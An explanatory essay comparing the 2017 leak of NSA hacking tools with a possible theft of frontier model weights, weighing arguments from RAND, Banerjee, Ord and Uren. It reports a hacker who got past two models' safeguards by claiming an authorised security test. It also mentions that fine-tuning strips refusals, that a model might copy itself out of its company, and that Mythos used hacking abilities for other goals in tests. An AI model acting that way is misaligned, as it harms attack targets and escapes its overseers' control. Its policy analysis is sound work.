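# How a leak of frontier model weights differs from a leak of hacking exploits

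## Exploits, model weights and what has leaked so far

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. The companies behind the most capable current models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell use of the model over the internet. Governments and researchers worry that someone could copy the weights and run the model without the company. To guess what would follow, some of them look to the 2017 leak of hacking tools that the United States National Security Agency (NSA) had used in secret. An anonymous group published the tools, and within weeks other people had used them to attack hospitals, and soon after, shipping lines and factories.

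In both cases, an organisation loses control of a dangerous computer file. How much anyone can predict from that similarity depends on what each file allows the person who obtains it to do.

### What a holder can do with each

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is code, or a technique, that uses a particular vulnerability to attack a system. EternalBlue, the best known of the NSA's leaked tools, used an arithmetic error in Microsoft's software for the first version of SMB (Server Message Block), a protocol Windows computers use to share files and printers. When the software converted a certain list of file attributes from an old format to a newer one, it could get the length wrong and set aside too little memory. It would then copy in more data than the space could hold, overwriting the memory next to it.

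That slip is the vulnerability. Triggering it carelessly only crashes the machine. EternalBlue is a sequence of network messages that first arranges what sits in the neighbouring memory and then triggers the overflow, so that the attacker's own instructions run in the core of the operating system. The attacker needs no password, and the user does not have to click anything.

A working exploit therefore only lets its holder get into machines that have the flaw. Any spying, theft or sabotage afterwards requires more software, which the attacker has to supply. An ordinary laptop is enough to run the exploit, and once somebody has packaged it neatly, the next user hardly needs to understand it.

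A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability, so the exploit no longer works on a patched machine. A flaw is called a zero-day until the vendor learns of it and an n-day afterward, by which time a patch usually exists. Patches protect only the machines they are installed on, and machines without Microsoft's fix stayed vulnerable to EternalBlue for years.

Model weights are billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, says they are stored in "what amounts to a single computer file". At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

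Leaked model weights do not attack anything on their own. To use them, the holder has to load them onto suitable hardware and run them, which engineers call inference. The holder can then ask the model for anything it can produce, such as a translation, a working program or a search for vulnerabilities in somebody else's code. The holder can also change how the model behaves by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

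Fine-tuning matters because it can remove much of the refusal behavior that developers train into their models. Developers also use safeguards outside the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has closed the accounts of users whose requests could have supported biological weapons work. These outside safeguards don't apply to someone running their own copy of a model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are "effectively meaningless". A thief with stolen weights would be in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, adds that thieves would lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial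 reasons to be careful.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the finished model but not the training data, the training code or the people who know how to make the next one. *Certified Safe* therefore goes a little too far when it treats having the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to such a theft, relies on a more careful formulation by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They argue that weights deserve special protection because they condense many costly inputs (computing power, processed data and improvements in algorithms), and that a thief could "in some (though not all) cases" use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

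### The 2017 leak

Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released fixes for six SMB vulnerabilities in the versions of Windows it still supported, with security bulletin MS17-010.

On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. The group had been releasing and trying to sell NSA material since August 2016, and nobody has publicly identified its members. The April release also included several other Windows exploits, a program for launching them, and an implant called DoublePulsar, which maintains access to a machine after a break-in. Anyone could download nearly the whole kit. By then the flaw that EternalBlue exploits had been an n-day for a month.

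Criminals were probably the first to make money from the leak. The security company Proofpoint found a campaign that used EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. The company said the campaign had begun by 2 May, and possibly as early as 24 April. Few victims noticed, since the main symptom was a slow computer.

The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, four weeks after the leak and 59 days after the patch. WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its makers had combined it with EternalBlue so that each infected machine searched for others to infect. Within two days Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. WannaCry would have spread further if Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had not registered a web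 address that the program looked up before it ran. Once the address was active, new copies stopped. Microsoft, unusually, released a free patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers had broken into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that much of Ukrainian business uses, and sent their malware out through it. Inside a company's network, it spread through EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance, and with passwords it collected from the memory of infected computers. One unpatched machine could yield an administrator's login, which let the malware into machines whose owners had installed the MS17-010 patch months before. NotPetya showed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

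The damage figures are repeated so often that they look more solid than they are. The usual figure for WannaCry, $4 billion, comes from Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, and was published in the week of the attack, before anyone had added up the losses. A narrower figure is better supported. In 2018 the UK health department put the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) in England at £92 million, of which about £19 million was for care that hospitals could not deliver and the rest was for repairing computer systems. The National Audit Office estimated that the NHS had cancelled some 19,000 appointments.

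The standard estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. Andy Greenberg published it in Wired in 2018 as a White House assessment, which is not public. Tom Bossert, who had been the president's homeland security adviser until that spring, confirmed it to him. Greenberg also listed losses at individual companies, which total about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drugmaker Merck, the largest loss listed. The remaining three quarters or so may well be real, since most firms never publish such costs, but the evidence for it is an official's word. None of these totals separates the damage done through EternalBlue from the damage done through stolen passwords.

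The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If they are right, states carried out the two attacks that made the leak famous. The lesser-known mining campaign is then better evidence of a state's tool passing to weaker attackers, meaning criminals, activists and lone hackers without the staff or budget of a state service.

### Losing an exploit, losing access, losing the weights

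News reports use "leak" for events that affect the owner in very different ways. The owner of a leaked exploit cannot get it back, but the software's vendor can make it useless by writing a patch that users install. Using an exploit also risks revealing it, because the attacker has to send it to the target, where a defender may record it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that an espionage group it calls Buckeye had been using variants of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the most likely explanation was that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

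A customer of an AI company sends requests to a model and gets back answers, but doesn't receive the weights. An intruder who obtains a customer's login gets the same access, which the company can end by closing the account.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case. Anthropic described the model as unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In April 2026, it gave the model to only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their own software first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private chat group were using the model the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about from an earlier hack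 of Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

The group kept using the model, but according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, it stuck to simple jobs such as building websites and made no security-related requests, so that Anthropic would not notice and shut it out. Anthropic's ability to monitor use and cut off access therefore affected the group's behaviour even before Anthropic had found the group. People running the weights on their own machines would have had no such reason to hold back. Neither account describes anyone copying the weights, although the headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article refers to a leaked model.

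In the same article, David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing from how easy the entry was and offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. He made a stronger point about the number of people with access, which was probably in the thousands across 40 companies. He thought that made a leak almost inevitable.

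Criminals also sell stolen access to models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes what Google's security teams call LLMjacking. Some thieves steal the digital keys a business uses to pay for a model, and others resell the access while the business gets the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Revoking the access ends the theft, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced, such as code, a list of flaws in a company's product, or answers that can be used to train another model (a technique called distillation).

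Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. It can ask websites to remove the file, but it cannot delete the copies people have saved, and it has no equivalent of a patch to send to everyone else. It may not even know about the theft, since copying the weights leaves the original in place.

### The record for weights

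In both of the well-known leaks of model weights, the source was someone who had legitimate access to them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. That July Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and after that it was hard to tell which uses of Meta's models the leak had made possible.

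The second case began on 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Testers soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because its answers resembled those of Mistral's paid model. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed it. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised version of an old model. Quantised models store each weight with fewer bits, so they need less memory. Mensch made no visible effort to get the model withdrawn.

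Neither leaked model was the best at the time, and no known attack on the scale of WannaCry resulted from either. But these cases are weak evidence about what would follow a frontier model leak, because the worry is about abilities these models lacked.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights in the strict sense as of December 2025, though intruders had got into leading AI companies in other ways, for instance into Microsoft's email. Thefts could still have gone unreported, since a state that had stolen weights would want to use them quietly. The Buckeye case went unreported for three years even though the group was attacking real targets with the tools. The companies' defenses also don't rule out a theft. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of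 RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, though Reuters could not verify the report.

No frontier developer is known to have confirmed a theft of its weights between then and mid-November 2026. A smaller company, Fireworks AI, has come close to reporting one. It runs models for more than 10,000 business customers and suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, early that month, intruders used the company's internal credentials to reach customer accounts. In the second, on 24 October, they came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. On 9 November Fireworks said the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*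 (2026). The Chinese report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers were affected.

The intruders therefore do seem to have reached model weights, though these were far from a frontier laboratory's. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so much of what it stores is already public, and the loss would be of versions that customers were still adapting. According to 杨, the thieves wanted to steal access keys for resale.

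The harm known so far has little to do with models. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, and that an intruder used credentials exposed in the breach to publish a malicious extension in the name of Cursor, which makes a programming tool.

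## Three views of how far the comparison holds

Nobody has confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, so predictions of the consequences have to rely on indirect evidence. Some people consider what a holder can do with weights and conclude that losing them would be worse than losing any exploit. Others consider what a large model costs to run and who could make money from one, and conclude that most thieves would gain little. Still others look at how similar secrets have leaked before and think the 2017 leak remains a fair guide.

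Most of these people were writing about security at AI companies or about open-weight models, not the NSA's tools, and the comparison with exploits only appears when their arguments are read alongside the events of 2017.

### Stolen weights as the graver loss

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND made the fullest case for guarding weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which starts from the gap between what a model costs to make and what it costs to use. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts before training) and enough computing power for inference, which means running the model. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer can remember it and a thief might work it out from the weights. By RAND's estimate, inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments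 of words that a model processes. RAND also cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before running such a model cost as much as training it.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo also said that neither the developer's monitoring nor the refusals trained into the model would stop a thief. He based the point about refusals on the LLaMA leak, which he considered a minor security failure because Meta planned to publish the model anyway.

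Nobody can recall leaked weights, either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point about models that developers publish on purpose. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because developers can hardly guard or monitor them and because released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication. A thief, unlike a publisher, may keep the file private, but the developer loses control either way.

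Amodei wrote this in his own defense. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Amodei denied ever wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, so his argument covers only models that can do serious harm. Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if buyers distrust open ones, which is a reason to check his premises but doesn't make them false.

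The next premise is that a capable model could help with many kinds of harm, whereas EternalBlue only opens Windows machines that have one flaw. In 2024, Nevo worried most about biology, because he thought no other technology could then kill as many people. He did not claim that models could already help kill on that scale, and said it was still unclear whether chatbots could make much difference to someone running experiments. Amodei worries that defenders might be too slow, because a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense takes years even when everything goes well. He thinks testing before release should settle whether this worry is justified.

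As an example of someone trying, Nevo gave ChaosGPT, a program that somebody built on GPT-4 within a month of the model's release and instructed to destroy humanity. The attempt didn't get very far. This shows that people will attempt such things for fun or out of malice, but not whether they could succeed.

Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, objected that the next generation of models would soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo thought this mattered for economic and strategic competition between countries, although even there a thief might gain years of advantage. It didn't matter for the danger that worried him most, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

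Politicians have taken up both parts of that answer. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt to get at their weights. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters), he warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click. In April, two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, had asked nine AI companies whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Khanna's warnings show how seriously officials take the possibility, but they don't show how likely either outcome is.

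Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and nobody could turn EternalBlue into something that broke a different kind of system. A stolen model can't be patched, and its holder can use it for many purposes and adapt it with further training. If these premises are right, WannaCry is too mild an example of what a theft of weights could lead to.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya is one of the few to have discussed weights and exploits together, in a commentary on Anthropic's proposals. It considers the worry about open weights sound in principle, and notes that nobody can revoke a downloaded model or limit how fast it runs on someone else's hardware. But it also calls exploits "reusable indefinitely". If they are, both kinds of leak are permanent, and patching no longer distinguishes them.

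### Stolen weights as an overrated loss

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee considers what a thief would do with the weights and finds several of the possible motives weak.

Banerjee thinks a thief would fail to make money by selling the public access to a stolen model, because he would be competing with the model's developer. Serving a large model cheaply takes huge numbers of specialised chips and enough customers to keep them busy, and Banerjee doubts that even Russia could match OpenAI's prices. A thief with an unreleased model might escape that competition for a while, but Banerjee assumes the developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief.

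Banerjee thinks selling the weights themselves would be little better. Only states racing to build advanced AI would want them, and although some might pay $100 million or more, they would pay less if free models were only a couple of months behind. A thief also wouldn't learn much about how to build the next model, because weights reveal the architecture but little about how the developer trained the model. However, if the company had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could try asking it for the company's secrets. One reader of the post doubted this would work on today's models, since their training data probably doesn't include such documents.

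Much of this depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. A thief's advantage over people who simply download a free model lasts about that long. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, partly because of their near-frontier performance. The lag may also shrink when users use more computing power on each question. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that smaller models can match larger ones this way, which narrows closed models' lead.

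The committee's main concern was American dependence on China, but it also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the free models' progress depends partly on models that outsiders can query, so a stolen model that nobody outside the company had ever used might keep its lead for longer.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supplied an economic argument. Developers can improve a model by spending more computing power on training it, which improves every later answer. They can also let the finished model use more computing power on each question, for instance by reasoning at length before it replies. Ord's rule of thumb is

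effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

where pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On this rule, a model that uses 100 times as much inference performs roughly like one with 25 times as much pre-training (10 to the power 1.4).

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, supposes that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. A thief who takes the weights saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost falls by about a factor of four each year as algorithms and chips improve, so after two years the stolen weights are worth a sixteenth as much. The thief still has to pay for the hundredfold inference, which will cost far more than the training he avoided if he uses the model on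 anything like the scale of today's leading models.

Ord and RAND disagree less than they seem to. RAND's half a cent is the price of a small amount of text, so a group that needs a few thousand good answers would pay little even if each answer took a hundred times the computing. Ord's argument is about someone who wants to run the model for millions of people or across a national economy.

Ord softened his conclusion later that year. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), moves the assumed plateau up to GPT-5, leaves the fourfold yearly fall out of the passage on theft, and says that scaling inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. It also adds a caveat that supports the opposing view. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, could take a weaker model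 and spend heavily on each question, so more models would be good enough to be dangerous.

The whole argument depends on training having levelled off, and Ord says he can't tell whether its growth has stopped or only slowed. He separately considers the possibility that developers use the extra inference during training and teach the next model from the results. The improvement would then be in the weights, so it seems a thief would get it too.

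A summary of *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that smaller models with heavy computing needs are harder for groups outside government to misuse, but also harder to protect from theft.

Banerjee lists exceptions to his view. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. A state could steal a model its developer uses only internally, and if that model sped up AI research fivefold (his example), a lagging country could leap ahead. The model might also copy itself out of the company. Activists might publish the weights out of conviction. He thinks states would not publish stolen weights, because doing so would reveal the theft. A developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then identify a published copy by typing in the phrase. He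 considers theft by weakly skilled attackers very unlikely and worries less about them than about states.

Banerjee says he dictated the post in seven minutes and polished it for an hour. It is a set of notes rather than a study, and its claims about prices and buyers are assumptions. But he identifies a real difference from 2017, when criminals could run EternalBlue on ordinary computers and were making money from it within weeks.

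### The older history as a fair guide

Tom Uren's conclusion fits the 2017 leak closely, though he does not mention leaked exploits. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in his cyber security policy newsletter in June 2026, responds to a warning that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. The warning came from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren thinks the agencies are right because free models already do ordinary hacking work well. He cites an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 against closed models released a month or two earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cyber security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

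However, his main evidence concerns closed models. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the working files of a young man in Addis Ababa who had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The man's instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the gaps by finding exposed services, writing exploit code and collecting data. Both models had safeguards, but he told them he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

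Uren concludes that a developer can't separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, so strict safeguards won't achieve much. If that's true, a thief who avoids safeguards by running the stolen weights himself gains less than Nevo supposes, at least for hacking. But we can't infer from one hacker's success how many others the safeguards deterred. Uren also believes, without having tested it, that this hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model he could run himself.

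Uren then anticipates a world where everyone has a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing the systems that attackers will target. Commoditisation is the term for this kind of spread, in which a tool that only a few skilled groups had becomes cheap and easy for many to use.

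Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls a precedent that Uren leaves out: bad actors obtained the NSA's tools, which contributed to WannaCry and NotPetya. She uses this to ask whether anyone can govern the cyber abilities of AI models. Like Uren, she finds reasons to doubt that restricting one model keeps the ability rare. Researchers at the security firm AISLE got openly available models to detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. But the researchers had first picked out the code that contained the flaws, and a security executive told Nolan that locating them was the hard part.

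Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar argument after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. Stamos, who had organised an open letter against the order, told Hendrix (2026) in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, though not uniquely good at it. He also said that it was particularly good at writing working exploits, so the alternatives he had in mind are not full substitutes.

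Nevo himself gives a simple argument that secrecy fails. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Nevo doubts that any company has 50 employees it can trust that far. But he does not conclude that security is hopeless, because every improvement makes an attack harder and reduces the number of groups able to carry one out. Uren and Nevo can therefore agree that no secret is perfectly safe and still disagree about whether keeping one for longer is worth the expense.

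Together these arguments make a case that none of the authors sets out in full. The NSA had strong reasons to keep its tools secret, and they still leaked. AI companies may well lose their model weights too, and if they don't, somebody else will publish a comparable model. The damage will then depend on how well the targets have prepared, as it did with WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix.

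After giving the NSA example, Nolan notes that a person had to choose to use those earlier hacking tools, whereas Anthropic found in safety tests that Mythos sometimes used its hacking abilities to pursue some other goal, in ways that surprised the company. The history may therefore be a good guide to how such tools get out but a poor guide to what they do afterwards. The comparison is also strongest for hacking, where defenders can fix flaws, and much weaker for the biological attacks that worry Nevo and Amodei.

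### The five points in dispute

These people disagree partly because they imagine different thieves. Nevo worries about a group that wants to kill on a large scale. Banerjee and Ord mostly discuss someone who wants money or a national advantage, and Uren has ordinary criminals in mind. Their positions still lead to different predictions on five points. The table's row on patching is an inference from their arguments.

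| Point in dispute | Stolen weights are the graver loss | Stolen weights matter less than they seem | The older history is a fair guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does patching retire a leaked exploit? | Largely, and weights have no equivalent (inferred) | Less important than whether free models make the stolen one obsolete (inferred) | Only where owners install the patch, so preparation decides the damage in both cases (inferred) |
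| Do stolen weights lose value with time? | As a competitive asset, yes; as a means of doing harm, no | Yes, within months if free models stay close behind | Yes, but only because attackers can get similar abilities for free, which leaves targets no safer |
| How broad and changeable are weights? | Very: one file serves many kinds of harm, and further training strips out refusals | Broad, but few uses pay the thief; Banerjee makes an exception for misuse without safeguards | Broad, but removing refusals adds little for ordinary hacking, where a plausible story already gets past them |
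| Does the need for hardware limit use? | Hardly: inference costs little beside training | Yes for use on a large scale; Ord excepts thieves with only a few tasks | For now; Uren expects very capable models on desktop computers |
| Would a theft spread to weaker attackers? | It could, and this is the worst case | Unlikely: states would keep the file to themselves, though activists might publish it | Yes, sooner or later, and through open-weight models even without a theft |

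## Does patching retire a leaked exploit?

The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls exploits "reusable indefinitely", while the case for treating stolen weights as the more serious loss assumes that a patch makes an exploit largely useless. EternalBlue's history supports both claims, depending on whether the targeted computer's owner has installed the patch.

One patch weakens every copy of an exploit at once, including copies held by people the vendor has never heard of. But the vendor has to learn of the flaw first, and then the owners of the machines have to install the patch. A leak usually helps the vendor find and fix the flaw sooner, since the vendor can study the exploit too, but it does much less to speed up installation.

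### How long exploits last in secret

The best evidence on secret exploits comes from a collection that a private group shared with RAND researchers. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that the group, which they call BUSBY, had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection was fairly typical of what a sophisticated state might hold.

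Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as alive until somebody publicly disclosed its flaw. Many of the exploits were still alive when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart couldn't simply average the lifetimes. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive the trial. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated a mean life of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter died within about 18 months, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

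The report's range of 5.39 to 8.84 years is the uncertainty around the average lifespan. The report also says that any given exploit will probably live that long, which can't be right if a quarter die within 18 months. Individual exploits vary far more, and Ablon and Bogart found no feature that predicted which would last. The type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

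They also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the stockpile in a typical year. The figure depends heavily on how often the holder checks: it was under 1% for 90-day periods and 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period. A mean life of 6.9 years at constant risk implies losing about 13.5% a year, more than double the 5.7% estimate. The two calculations probably cover different sets of exploits. For example, the lifetime estimate leaves out flaws that nobody will ever patch, while 40% is the share of all 207 exploits that had died.

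Disclosure is only one way for an exploit to stop working. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because the vendor rewrote the code for other reasons, without noticing the flaw. None blamed a leak or a customer's use of the exploit, although they had little way of knowing what their customers did.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out a gap in this evidence. RAND measured how often flaws become public, but critics of government secrecy want to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. A low rate of public rediscovery doesn't settle that, though it does suggest that an owner who keeps an exploit secret can expect to use it for years. The NSA had EternalBlue for five years or more, which is about the median.

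### When to use a weapon that will stop working

In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to cause harm is so short-lived. How long it lasts depends on the type of flaw, how the attacker gets into the target, the payload (the software that does the damage), and the attacker and defender. For example, a flaw in a chip is much harder to fix than a flaw in software.

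Smeets concludes that this short life favors great powers, partly because a state has to keep paying for replacements. RAND later estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if there were exactly five. Criminals can get a leaked exploit for free, but few could afford to replace it.

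The owner also has to decide when to use the weapon, since using it may reveal it, and it may stop working if the owner waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They call any means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers a "resource" and describe it with two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it now.

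The stakes, s, are what success would be worth this year. The owner knows the current stakes but only the odds of future ones, and picks a Threshold, T, the lowest stakes at which to strike. With G(T) for the average gain when the owner does strike, and w for the discount applied to each year of delay, the resource is worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate their model with a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Suppose an unused exploit has a 0.8 chance of still working the next year (its Persistence, P), a used one has a 0.4 chance (its Stealth, S), and the yearly discount factor w is 0.9. An owner who uses the exploit whenever the stakes are 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains an average of 4.5 each time, which makes the exploit worth 3 / 0.52, or 5.77. It is worth 5.47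 if used every year and only 2.94 if the owner waits for a 6. RAND's mean exploit life implies a Persistence of about 0.87 a year, and the best threshold here is still 3.

After a leak, if the vendor is about to publish a patch, Persistence might fall to 0.1. With Stealth again at half of Persistence, the best threshold drops to 1 and the resource is worth 3.66, nearly all of it from the first use. Axelrod and Iliev don't work through a leak, but their model implies that the original owner and everyone with a new copy should use it immediately. They add that criminals who steal credit card data face much the same stakes every day, so they should use a resource as soon and for as long as they can. The people who used EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency behaved like this, starting between 10 and 18 days after the leak.

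A blogger at the University of Kent complained that using Axelrod and Iliev's model means guessing some probabilities and then measuring things nobody can measure. That is fair, and Axelrod and Iliev leave the estimation of these quantities to future research. But the model's basic result, that an exploit about to expire is worth using now, doesn't depend on precise numbers.

Their case studies also show why an exploit can keep working after a patch comes out. They attribute the long run of Chinese army espionage partly to victims who had not installed patches for known flaws. Persistence and Stealth therefore depend on the target as well as the exploit, and the same exploit can be useless against one company and reliable against another.

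### The race between attackers and owners

*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that an attacker can reuse a cyberweapon, even on the same target, until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, takes the weapon apart, and writes and installs a patch. This is a reply to people who argue that a cyberweapon works only once because its first use gives it away.

Vendors can take a while to write a patch. Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study in which about 30% of published vulnerabilities had no patch after a month, with similar rates for Microsoft, Apple and Linux. System owners then take time to install the patch, often longer than the vendor took to write it.

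The telecoms company Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how long organisations take to patch flaws. The 2024 edition found that organisations took around 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws attackers were already known to be using, and about 8% were still open after a year. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access equipment that connect a company to the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these during the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

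Attackers are usually quicker than the people installing patches. A patch helps attackers because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the vendor changed. In Ablon and Bogart's data, skilled developers who had already found a usable flaw took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit, and 71% of the exploits took a month or less. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the average gap between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

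More recent figures look worse for defenders. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, reported that 32.1% of the vulnerabilities newly seen under attack in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day of their public disclosure, up from 23.6% in 2024. Rapid7's *The 2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) also found that, for the second time in three years, zero-days caused more of the mass break-ins than already known flaws did. Even diligent owners can't prevent zero-day attacks by patching, because no patch exists yet.

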